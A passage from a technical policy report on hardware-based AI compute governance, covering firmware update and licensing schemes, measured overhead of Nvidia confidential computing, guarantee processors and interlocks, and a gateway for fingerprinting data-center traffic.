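Broader scans suggest that many BMCs stay vulnerable for years. TechSpot reports on research that HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented in August 2026. Of more than 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, 54 percent had at least one critical vulnerability, as did nearly 29 percent of 126,761 inside corporate networks. These figures overstate neglect, because as many as 75,000 of the exposed machines had a weakness in the design of a management protocol, known since 2013, and Moore had only just discovered some of the other flaws. Enterprise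 servers also get less attention than a cluster worth billions of dollars. Even so, the owners of these machines had a strong interest in fixing them.

The weeks between AMI's release and the server makers' own patches may matter most for a governance update. A rule requiring new BMC firmware within 30 days of AMI's release would have put Lenovo's and Gigabyte's customers in breach before they had anything to install. A fair deadline would have to start when each server's maker releases its version.

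### Refusal, delay and return to an older version

An operator who does not want an update can refuse it, put it off, or install it and later go back to the old version.

Sellers can deal with refusal mainly through contracts, by making the update a condition of technical support or of the next order. This hardly works on customers who don't need the seller. Some operators may refuse a harmless reporting rule because they fear the same chip could receive a much stricter one next year. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device should accept an update only if a set number of parties, say three out of five, have signed it, so that no single government or company could impose a restriction. They also consider a fallback version that would run the accelerator at reduced speed and that nobody could revoke. This would reassure operators, but nobody could repair a security hole in the fallback without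 the operators' cooperation.

Attestation lets an auditor see which GPUs still run outdated code and ask the operator why, but it doesn't by itself make the operator install updates sooner.

Rollback protection prevents a chip from returning to an old firmware version once the minimum version stored in the chip has been raised. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes that owners raise the minimum when they first install the new firmware and then prove by attestation that they have done so. The proof matters because a chip running the new version can still accept the old one if its minimum hasn't been raised. Raising the minimum also means that operators can't go back to the old version if the new one fails. A sensible compromise would give them a few weeks to test the new version before they have to raise the minimum, with attestation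 showing whether anyone goes back in the meantime. Update protection can also have flaws, so a determined operator might still get around these measures.

How much compulsion is needed depends on what the update is for. Petrie and Aarne argue that voluntary updates are enough if the mechanism only has to prove how someone used the accelerators. If a rule lowers the limit on a training run from 10^26 operations to 10^25, an accelerator on the old version can still certify that a run stayed below 10^26, but its certificate will name the old rule, so anyone checking for compliance with the new one will see that the proof is missing. Voluntary updates work as long as somebody insists on that proof. A customer or treaty partner might, and a regulator could treat a missing certificate as a violation.

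Voluntary updates are not enough if the accelerator itself has to enforce the new limit. An operator who wants to train a model with 10^26 operations can keep the old version installed, and the accelerator will still allow the training run.

One proposal is to combine updates with licensing, in which an accelerator stops working unless it regularly receives a signed license. Each license would also specify a minimum firmware version. If the new license requires version 8 and the accelerator runs version 7, the accelerator stops until the operator updates it. Operators can't avoid the update by ignoring the new license, because the old one eventually expires. The license is a small file that can arrive by any route, so the accelerator needs no internet connection.

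### How long a license should last

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a three-month license. An operator who renewed the day before a rule changed could ignore the new rule for the full three months. If renewal dates are spread evenly through the year, the average delay is half that, and about a third of the accelerators would have to comply within the first month.

Shorter licenses reduce the delay but require more renewals. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs needs 400,000 licenses a year if each lasts three months, and 5.2 million if each lasts a week. Software can handle most of that work. An outage is the greater danger, because a fleet of that size loses 100,000 GPU-hours every hour if its licenses run out while the licensing service is down. Operators would therefore want to renew early. But if they can collect the next three-month license two weeks before the current one ends, the longest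 possible delay grows to three and a half months.

For isolated sites, Petrie and Aarne propose data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Licenses could then come in as often as necessary without letting the site's data out.

Petrie's 2024 firmware design would make a chip stop working without a valid license. It measures how long a license lasts by counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His sample license allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. An idle chip uses none of this allowance, so an operator could save up licenses and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie would require operators to show by attestation that they had used their old licenses before they got new ones.

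Petrie's simplest version has two more drawbacks. A chip loses the rest of its license when it powers off, which some firmware updates require. Operators would lose more by updating partway through a longer license. The chip also has to record each license it has used, to prevent reuse, and Petrie guesses that a chip's fuses may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. With 100 bits and one bit per license, weekly licenses would fill the space in less than two years, while three-month licenses would take 25 years. Chips without enough space could instead request fresh permission each time they start, but this would make the system more complicated.

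A regulator could issue monthly licenses without raising the minimum version each time. It could then give operators three months to test each routine update and still be able to act within a month in an emergency. That seems better than a three-month license for everything, provided the licensing service is reliable. Operators who worry about outages would still have reason to ask for backup servers or a second organization that could issue licenses.

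### The problem of the first update

Minimum-version licenses work only on chips that already require a license. An H100 with its current firmware doesn't require one, so it will keep working whatever minimum version a license specifies. Someone has to persuade or compel the owner to install the first update, because the chip itself can't enforce it.

Petrie would prefer a regulation that compels operators to install and keep the update. Where that isn't possible, he suggests working through BIS, the export-control agency. Some chip buyers have a "presumption of approval", meaning that BIS expects to approve their purchases, and they could lose it if they did not update the chips they already have. This threat would be serious for a cloud company that plans to buy every new generation of chips, but would mean little to a company that has stopped buying or that BIS would turn down anyway.

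He also suggests making the update a condition of the warranty. This is weaker, because a warranty expires and an owner may give it up.

Nvidia could also bundle the licensing code with software its customers want. Meta notes that moving to a new version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs, may require a new driver on every machine. If that driver's firmware included the licensing code, operators would install it to get the new features. Those who refused could keep their old driver, but they would miss more features over time. Operators might also start to distrust every Nvidia update and put off security patches.

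These measures are largely ineffective for smuggled chips, whose owners have no warranty or approved orders to lose and are already breaking the law. The first update would mostly reach companies that were going to follow the rules anyway. That still helps a little, because investigators could concentrate on the chips that had not been updated.

Updates are much easier to get onto chips that Nvidia has not yet sold. Petrie points out that the factory could load the licensing firmware and set the minimum version before the chips ship, so no operator would have to agree. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects the share of more secure chips to rise gradually, and treats such firmware as a supplement to export controls. Owners will have to be persuaded to update every chip that ships before the factory makes this change.

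## Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs and its measured overhead

A software update can only enable features that a chip's circuits already support. Confidential computing, which keeps a workload hidden from the machine's operator, needed circuits that Nvidia first included in its Hopper generation. Nvidia then took more than a year to release the firmware and drivers customers needed to use it.

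On the host, the CPU encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine so that even the operator's own system software can't read it. On the GPU, hardware blocks outside access to the chip's memory. The CPU and GPU both sign attestation reports, so an outsider can check which software the virtual machine loaded. An AI developer could use this to prove something about a workload without handing over the model. In tests on real hardware, turning on confidential mode reduced a GPU's output by between almost nothing and about 40 percent.

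### From the first H100 to encrypted racks

Nvidia added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old firmware in the Turing and Ampere generations. Hopper added a root of trust on the die and a start-up process that measures the firmware for attestation. A software update cannot add confidential mode to older chips. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) list the A100, the leading Ampere chip, among the GPUs on which Nvidia does not support confidential computing.

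The H100 went on sale in 2022 with the necessary circuits, but Nvidia still had to write secure firmware, change the CUDA driver and set up the attestation checks. Nvidia opened a private preview in July 2023. The formal release came with CUDA 12.4 and supported a single GPU at a time; its release notes are dated February 2024 (Nvidia, 2024). *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) reports that Microsoft made confidential H100 machines generally available to cloud customers on September 24, 2024, and recommends them for small and medium-sized models.

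Large models need several GPUs, which Nvidia's confidential computing did not support until April 2025 (Hiller 2025, *NVIDIA Launches Secure AI General Availability with Enhanced Protection*). The mode that added this support, Protected PCIe, gives one customer a whole server with eight H100s or H200s (the H200 is a Hopper chip with more memory) and the four switches that connect them. It requires firmware 1.7.0 and a newer driver. To improve performance, Nvidia removed encryption from NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs, which again means trusting whoever guards the server.

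Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, but its August 2025 release notes (Nvidia, 2025) still listed the B200, a Blackwell data-center GPU, for single-GPU use only. A user in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a newer driver. The earliest dated production use seems to be by the cloud company Corvex, which finished its deployment on March 3, 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*.

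With Vera Rubin, Nvidia is extending confidential computing to a full 72-GPU rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would start selling the racks in the second half of the year, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* later described production as ramping up. Nobody appears to have published a measured overhead for Vera Rubin yet.

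Customers therefore waited over a year after the H100's launch for single-GPU support and about two and a half years for eight GPUs. A governance function that needs both new silicon and new software could face a similar delay after the chips arrive. But Nvidia didn't have to replace the H100s it had already sold, because they had the necessary circuits and lacked only the software.

The server's CPU may still be an obstacle, because confidential mode needs one that can run confidential virtual machines. In 2024 Nvidia listed only two generations of AMD server CPUs and one of Intel's as supported, so someone with an H100 in an unsupported server would have needed a different server as well as the driver.

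### Where the time goes

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured a speed loss of about 0.2 percent when multiplying large matrices on a B300, a later Blackwell GPU. Access controls protect the GPU's memory, so the chip doesn't have to encrypt and decrypt everything it stores there. Most of the delay comes from moving data or commands into or out of the GPU.

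Normally, a GPU fetches its input directly from the host's memory. In confidential mode it can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the transfer takes a detour:

1. The driver encrypts the data on the CPU.
2. It puts the encrypted copy in a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that both sides can reach.
3. The GPU copies the data from the bounce buffer and decrypts it.

Results return the same way. Yin and Wang measured 55 gigabytes a second from CPU to GPU with confidential mode off and 11 with it on. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 10 gigabytes a second on a B200. They found that only about one CPU core encrypts data for each GPU at a time, and that adding threads didn't help.

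Slow transfers matter little if the model stays in the GPU's memory, but a great deal if the operator keeps loading new models. On a B300 in confidential mode, a standard loader took 287 seconds to load the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-120B. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel.

Launching work on the GPU also adds delay. The CPU sends the GPU small programs called kernels, often more than a hundred to produce one token (a word or part of a word). In confidential mode, each launch passes through an encrypted command channel. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per launch with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. In a test imitating a language model that needs 181 launches per step, each step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. When they recorded all the launches in advance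 and sent them as one package, known as a CUDA graph, the times were 2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds.

Confidential mode also slows the software that serves models. To save time, this software usually copies the latest token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the CPU thread that prepares the next step, leaving the GPU idle. In one test on a B200, with an 8-billion-parameter model answering 64 requests at once, throughput fell from 11,137 tokens a second to 6,805. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate CPU thread and made related changes. In a test with these changes, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1 percent of throughput for typical requests.

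The two teams disagree about which of these delays matters most. Asad and Grunseid mainly blame kernel launches that the software doesn't bundle. Yin and Wang ruled out launches in their own test because launching every kernel separately slowed both modes equally. They traced nearly all the lost time to 1,138 small copies into freshly allocated memory, which took 44 times as long as usual. The launch explanation looks incomplete, because 181 launches at 12 extra microseconds each add 2.2 milliseconds, while the imitation model slowed by 3.7 milliseconds. The disagreement matters little in practice, since both teams recommend fewer and larger exchanges between CPU and GPU.

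Encrypted NVLink also slows work spread over several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid timed an all-reduce, an operation in which GPUs combine their partial results, on four B200s. With encryption, the rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a drop of 16 percent, although their paper gives it as 10 percent. Very small messages slowed down more, taking 14.5 microseconds to arrive instead of 3.7.

### Why large batches hide the cost and training may not

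Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A server normally processes many requests together as a batch, and each step produces one new token for every request in the batch. Many of the delays in confidential mode occur once per step, regardless of how many requests are in the batch.

If a step normally takes T milliseconds and confidential mode adds a fixed c milliseconds, the share of throughput lost is

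loss = c / (T + c)

In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, with a batch of 8, T was 4.5 milliseconds and c was 2.3, so the loss was 34 percent. If a much larger batch increased T to 20 milliseconds while c stayed the same, the loss would fall to 10 percent. At 50 milliseconds, it would be about 4 percent.

By the same formula, the percentage overhead is larger on faster chips, because a new GPU shortens T while c depends mostly on the CPU and the link to it. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on two Blackwell GPUs and found that confidential mode reduced performance by about 10 percent on the slower RTX Pro 6000 but 26 percent on the B300. Old H100 results may therefore understate the overhead on new hardware with the same software.

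Training benefits less from batching. GPUs that train a model together repeatedly exchange gradients (the corrections each has calculated for the model's weights) and often intermediate results. Encryption slows every byte of this traffic, so sending more data at once doesn't eliminate the overhead, which depends mainly on how much of the exchange the GPUs can do while they are calculating.

With the all-reduce speeds above, an exchange takes 19 percent longer, so a job that spends half its time waiting for exchanges would take about 9 percent longer overall. When Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, each step took 13 percent longer. The lower all-reduce speed alone would explain that only if the job spent about 70 percent of its time waiting, so the longer delay on small messages probably contributed too.

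All of this happened inside one server, but a frontier training run uses thousands. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on the systems tested so far. Data must instead pass through the CPU and the bounce buffer before it goes out on the network, and through another CPU when it arrives. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones.

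A newer standard, TDISP, would let a GPU or network card exchange data with the confidential virtual machine without the bounce buffer, but the Blackwell systems in these tests did not yet support it. No one seems to have published measurements of a large training run across many servers in confidential mode, even though many proposed AI rules are about such runs.

### What the tests found

Studies calculate overhead differently. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but it divides the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Dividing by the normal speed gives 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The table uses the normal speed throughout, so a job that takes twice as long is listed as a 50 percent loss of speed.

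The other tests come from five teams besides those already mentioned:

- Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran the early H100 and H200 inference benchmark.
- Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied training on several GPUs.
- Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, made one H100 switch between models.
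- Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives the company's own results for a B300 server.
- *EnclaveX* (2026) tested an H200 and confirmed that the loss shrinks with larger batches and longer inputs.

The last of these is missing from the table because its main result concerns attestation.

| Test | GPUs | Model and task | Batch size or load | Baseline | Throughput lost |
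|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, inference | 1; maximum load | Mode off | 6.9%; 3.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, inference | 1; maximum load | Mode off | 8.8%; 7.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, training | 1 per GPU | No encryption | 98%; 67% after tuning |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B, inference | Several sizes | Ordinary cloud machine | 4.4–7.5% |
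| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | Several traffic patterns | Mode off | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral 7B, inference | 10 requests a second | Mode off | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3 30B, inference | 5 requests a second | Mode off | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, inference | 1.19 requests a second | Mode off | 1.1% |
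| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6 27B, inference | 128 at once | Mode off, default settings | 21%; 9% after changing one setting |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3 8B, unpatched inference | 64 at once | Same server, mode off | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, patched inference | 1–32 at once | Same server, mode off | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched inference | 32 at once | Same server, mode off | About 3% |
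| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B model, training | Not stated | Same server, mode off | 12%; 19% with 8-bit arithmetic |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5 397B, inference | 4–256 at once | Mode off | 1.0–7.5% |

The 98 percent loss is the least useful figure in the table because it comes from a substitute for Nvidia's software. Nvidia had not released drivers for encrypted multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' general-purpose circuits. They validated these programs against a real H100, but only on a single GPU.

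They attribute the slowdown to frequent encryption and decryption. In a common method of exchanging gradients, n GPUs pass pieces around a ring, and each exchange involves 4 × (n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption. GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges per training step, or 1,704 rounds on four GPUs. Each GPU also handled a batch of only one, so it had little calculation to do in the meantime. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown from about 42-fold to 3-fold. These results suggest why Nvidia removed NVLink encryption from Hopper's multi-GPU mode and built special circuits for it into Blackwell, but they are a poor guide to how much encryption slows Blackwell.

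Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found a large performance loss because their H100 kept moving models in and out of its memory, which made slow encrypted transfers a regular part of the job.

The near-zero results also call for caution because they come from slow or lightly loaded systems. Besides the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, Zhu and colleagues tested one with 70 billion parameters and found practically no loss on the H100. But that model produced only about 2.5 tokens a second even with confidential mode off, so a delay of a few milliseconds per token would be hard to notice. Yin and Wang's loss of 1.1 percent likewise comes from a server that received little more than one request a second and had spare capacity.

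It is harder to explain why Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 15 percent or more on an H100 when Chrapek and colleagues measured at most 7.5 percent. The type of request may explain part of the difference. In the Mistral test, nearly 90 percent of the time for each request passed before the first token appeared, and Zhu and colleagues found that confidential mode on an H100 delayed the first token by 19 percent but later tokens by only 8 percent. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the slowdown occurred. They advise operators to set aside 15 to 25 percent extra capacity at first and then test their own workloads.

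Answer length made a similar difference on eight B200s. The 3 percent loss for MiniMax-M2.7 was measured with answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss was 14 percent, because processing the prompt requires a lot of traffic between GPUs and makes up a larger share of the total work when the answer is short.

Some of the improvement from tuning depends on the choice of baseline. When Yin and Wang turned off the software feature meant to overlap copying with calculation, confidential mode was only about 1 percent slower than normal mode with the same setting. But turning the feature off also slows a normal GPU by 8 percent. An operator who would otherwise leave it on therefore loses 9 percent, which is the fairer figure.

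All three sets of Blackwell results come from organizations with a stake in confidential computing. Yin works at Phala, Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Nvidia sells the chips. The more independent tests, from ETH Zurich, Mozilla, and the University of Murcia with IBM, all used Hopper. Phala and Confidential.ai published some very unflattering numbers, which makes their better ones more believable. Still, most of Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs, and Asad and Grunseid's single runs varied by about 2 percentage points.

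Confidential computing probably reduces the performance of a well-tuned Blackwell server doing inference by 1 to 8 percent. Software that nobody has adapted for it could lose 15 to 40 percent. Training within one server probably loses 10 to 20 percent, though this estimate comes from a single team's tests.

### What the lost output is worth

A 5 percent loss across 100,000 GPUs equals the output of 5,000 GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so the lost output is equivalent to that of about $150 million worth of GPUs. To replace it, the operator would need about 105,300 GPUs in total (100,000 / 0.95), rather than 105,000, because the extra GPUs also lose 5 percent.

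At the same price, a 3 percent loss costs $90 million, the 12 percent loss in training costs $360 million, and the 39 percent loss with unpatched software costs nearly $1.2 billion. These figures exclude the cost of buildings and electricity for the extra GPUs.

The loss also lasts as long as the mode is on. At $2 an hour each, 5,000 GPUs rent for about $88 million a year, whereas one two-hour firmware update across the whole fleet costs about $400,000.

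Well-tuned inference costs roughly 1 to 5 percent more, an increase that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept without high-level backing. Training that loses 12 percent of its output costs about 13 percent more per unit of work and would need that backing. At a 39 percent loss, each unit costs 64 percent more, and no operator would accept that without fixing the software first.

### Attestation alone or the full mode

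Attestation adds far less overhead because it happens only occasionally. Nvidia says it typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to later requests. *EnclaveX* offers some support from outside the company. It added a layer that handles only attestation to an H200 already in confidential mode, and the speed of a Llama 3.1 8B model didn't change.

Neither source gives the time for one check, but even a slow one would cost little. If a daily check stopped every GPU for 10 seconds, it would take up about 0.01 percent of the day. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, that equals the output of 12 GPUs, or around $200,000 a year at the same rental price. The GPUs may not have to stop at all during a check.

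A rule that only requires identifying a chip or its firmware can therefore avoid nearly all of the overhead discussed here. Neither Fleet Intelligence's daily check nor a ping-based location check requires encrypting the workload's traffic.

The full mode is useful when someone needs trustworthy evidence about the workload itself. Suppose a regulator wants to run a safety test on a company's model, but the company won't share the weights. Both could inspect the test program. The company would then run it in a confidential virtual machine, and attestation would show the regulator that the machine had loaded the agreed program. Encryption would stop the operator's software from changing the data on its way to the GPU.

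The output lost under such a rule depends on how long confidential mode has to stay on. If safety tests take up 1 percent of a fleet's time, even a 39 percent loss during the tests reduces the fleet's total output by only about 0.4 percent. Requiring confidential mode for every training run would reduce output much more, and nobody yet knows by how much for runs across many servers.

Confidential mode also makes some kinds of oversight harder. It disables Nvidia's tools for recording the GPU's activity in detail, because they could leak protected data. Petrie and Aarne point out that it also blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. A guarantee processor added to the server could not use those memory readings as evidence unless Nvidia changed the design.

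The protection also has gaps. Yin and Wang found that on a B300 server shared between customers, a customer could verify the GPUs but not the software that sets up the switches between them. The customer has to trust the operator about that software, and a regulator investigating the operator would have to do the same. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing systems.

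## Adding governance through network cards, board controllers and enclosures

Confidential computing relies on keys that Nvidia burned into the GPU and on nobody with access to the building attacking the hardware. A government checking a rival's data center could not accept either condition. Petrie and Aarne designed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) for such cases. In their design, a guarantee processor observes the accelerator, and a secure enclosure protects both from the accelerator's owner.

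*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea, proposing a version meant to resist even hostile states, in which any tampering would permanently disable the chip. A year later, Petrie and Aarne looked for versions that could be ready sooner. They concluded that an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough if the goal is to verify how someone has used a chip. The enclosure has to disable the chip only if the goal is to guarantee how its owner will use it in the future.

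Cryptographers can in theory prove facts about a computation without revealing the computation or using special hardware. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls such proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

Suppose a company has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. The guarantee processor collects measurements from the company's accelerators, checks them against the limit, and signs a certificate if the training run complied. The company can show a regulator the certificate without revealing the model's weights or code.

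Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to redo the work of one streaming multiprocessor, the unit of a GPU that does the arithmetic. A Blackwell chip has 192 of these, so the guarantee processor could recheck about 0.5 percent of the GPU's work. That would be enough to catch large-scale cheating if it rechecked calculations at random. If it rechecked one in 192, an operator who falsified 880 calculations would escape detection about 1 percent of the time.

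The regulator and the company both need to trust the guarantee processor, even if neither trusts the factory that made it. The designers could publish the whole design so inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could also use an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture, because its regular structure makes hidden changes easier to spot. Or they could install three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree.

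A trustworthy processor is of little use if the owner can feed it false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The interlock can record, encrypt or block this traffic. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so Nvidia would have to reveal less about how its chips work.

Encryption lets the interlock control which accelerators work together. The operator first declares which ones will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then creates an encryption key and sends it only to the accelerators on that list, so others can't read the data. A regulator could limit the size of a cluster by requiring its approval for each list. Some network switches add up the accelerators' partial results as they pass through, but switches can't do that with encrypted data unless they have guarantee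 processors too.

Petrie and Aarne also describe how interlocks could count the operations behind a model trained on many accelerators:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The accelerator's interlock creates a new ID and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its log, which lists every accelerator that contributed to the data and how many operations each has done.
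4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. If an accelerator is already listed, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

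A log of a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider small next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Sending it at 100 gigabytes a second would still take 0.3 milliseconds, which is long for a job that sends many short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some accelerators could summarize the counts of a whole group.

An operator could also try to restart the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the interlock could accept only data that an auditor had recorded months earlier. With a three-month delay, an operator limited to 10^26 operations per run would need about ten runs and more than two years of waiting to reach 10^27.

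### Places to attach the processor

On existing servers, the guarantee processor could go in a spare slot, replace the management controller or replace the network card.

| Location | What it can observe | Can it stop work? | Ease of swapping | Trust in its readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe card | GPU memory, where the GPU permits direct reads | Not by itself | Easy if a slot is free | Limited, because readings pass through other components |
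| BMC or DC-SCM | Power use and board status, possibly GPU memory | Yes, by cutting power | Easy for a plug-in module, hard for a soldered BMC | Limited, because it is off the main data path |
| Network card or DPU | Traffic between servers, and GPU memory through direct reads | It can block jobs that span servers, but not work inside one | Possible, but disruptive | Good for traffic, weaker for GPU memory |

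PCIe is the standard connection for add-in cards. Each tray of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack (the NVL72) has eight PCIe slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, although confidential mode currently blocks this. A card in one of these slots could sample the model while it trains. But the samples pass through several other components before reaching the card, and a skilled owner might replace them with false ones.

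The BMC already monitors the server's power use. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware, and their pattern can help show what kind of work the GPUs are doing. But they can't identify the model, so they are most useful for checking other evidence. Older BMCs are soldered to the motherboard, but newer servers can put the same functions on a plug-in module, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which operators can replace without replacing the motherboard. Nvidia made the NVL72's module 10 percent smaller than the standard size but kept the electrical connections the same, so these racks would need a smaller version of any governance module.

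Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for an outside company to modify. Training a large model requires constant traffic between servers, and the network card handles all of it. Recent cards also have programmable processors and encryption hardware. The main obstacle is that the largest cloud companies have designed their own network hardware and software, which would be expensive to replace.

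Amazon's Nitro system shows that a network card can do this kind of job. It moves security-sensitive work from the server's main processors to a separate card, which isolates customers' virtual machines from one another. Amazon also fits its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, so those racks can work with another company's card. But Amazon designs the card, owns the server and wants the protection. Nitro is therefore good evidence that the engineering is possible, but weak evidence that a card could control an owner who wants to get around it.

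Replacing the cards would be a large but manageable job. An NVL72 tray has four GPUs and four network cards that connect it to other racks, so a fleet of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 trays and 100,000 of these cards. If each tray took one technician two hours, the work would require 50,000 hours of labor, or about 25 person-years. The fleet would lose about $400,000 worth of working time, the same as in a two-hour firmware update. The cards themselves would probably cost far more.

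The racks also have separate networks for internet traffic and for server management. An interlock that covered only the network between racks would not restrict these, so they would need their own controls.

### Traffic that never reaches the network card

NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same server or rack bypasses the network card, which receives only data sent over the slower PCIe connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne give speeds of about 3,000 gigabytes a second between an H100 and its memory, 900 over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe.

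An interlock on a faster link would see more but would have to handle far more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so encrypting a link that carries B bytes a second requires computing power equal to this share of the GPU's own:

share = 75 × B / (1.98 × 10^15)

The share is about 0.5 percent for PCIe, 3 percent for NVLink and 11 percent for memory. Dedicated encryption circuits might do better. An interlock on the memory connection would also need a new chip design, because that connection is inside the GPU package.

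How much the gap matters depends on the rule. Eight H100s in one server, running nonstop at that theoretical maximum, would take about 200 years to do 10^26 operations. Anyone training a model with that much computation has to connect many servers, and the traffic between them must pass through network cards. But the gap grows as racks get larger and faster. A rack of 72 GPUs, each ten times as fast as an H100, could reach 10^26 operations in a little over two years.

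A network-card interlock could therefore enforce a limit on the largest training runs for now. It would be much less useful against someone who fine-tunes a small model or runs a forbidden one, because all of that work can stay inside one rack. The card could check for such work by reading GPU memory, but those readings are easier to fake than network traffic.

### Monitoring the edge of the data center

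Another approach is to monitor traffic on the cables that connect the data center to the outside world, which requires far fewer devices than replacing a card for every GPU. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that all of this traffic would pass through.

The gateway first overwrites parts of each message's header that could hide a secret code. It uses random numbers that the operator and the inspector generate together, so neither can choose them. It then releases the messages on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a code. Finally, it computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector.

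The operator keeps the original data. The inspector can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work to see whether it produces the same output. If the operator has altered the data, the hash won't match.

Optical splitters copy the light in the cables so that both sides can watch what the gateway sends. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied, which avoids one of the hardest problems with a shared guarantee processor.

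The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it doesn't stop the work itself. It also leaves a fairly large leak, because small rounding differences make a model's output slightly unpredictable, and an operator could use this to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden data could total 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues call this a worst case, and software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could mostly close the leak.

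They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labor. So far they have only a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. A typical data-center link carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans message headers at that speed, so at least the header cleaning looks achievable.

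### Enclosures, cooling and repairs

A secure enclosure can surround one chip, a server, a rack or more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the flexHEG series, also allows one guarantee processor to manage several chips in the same enclosure.

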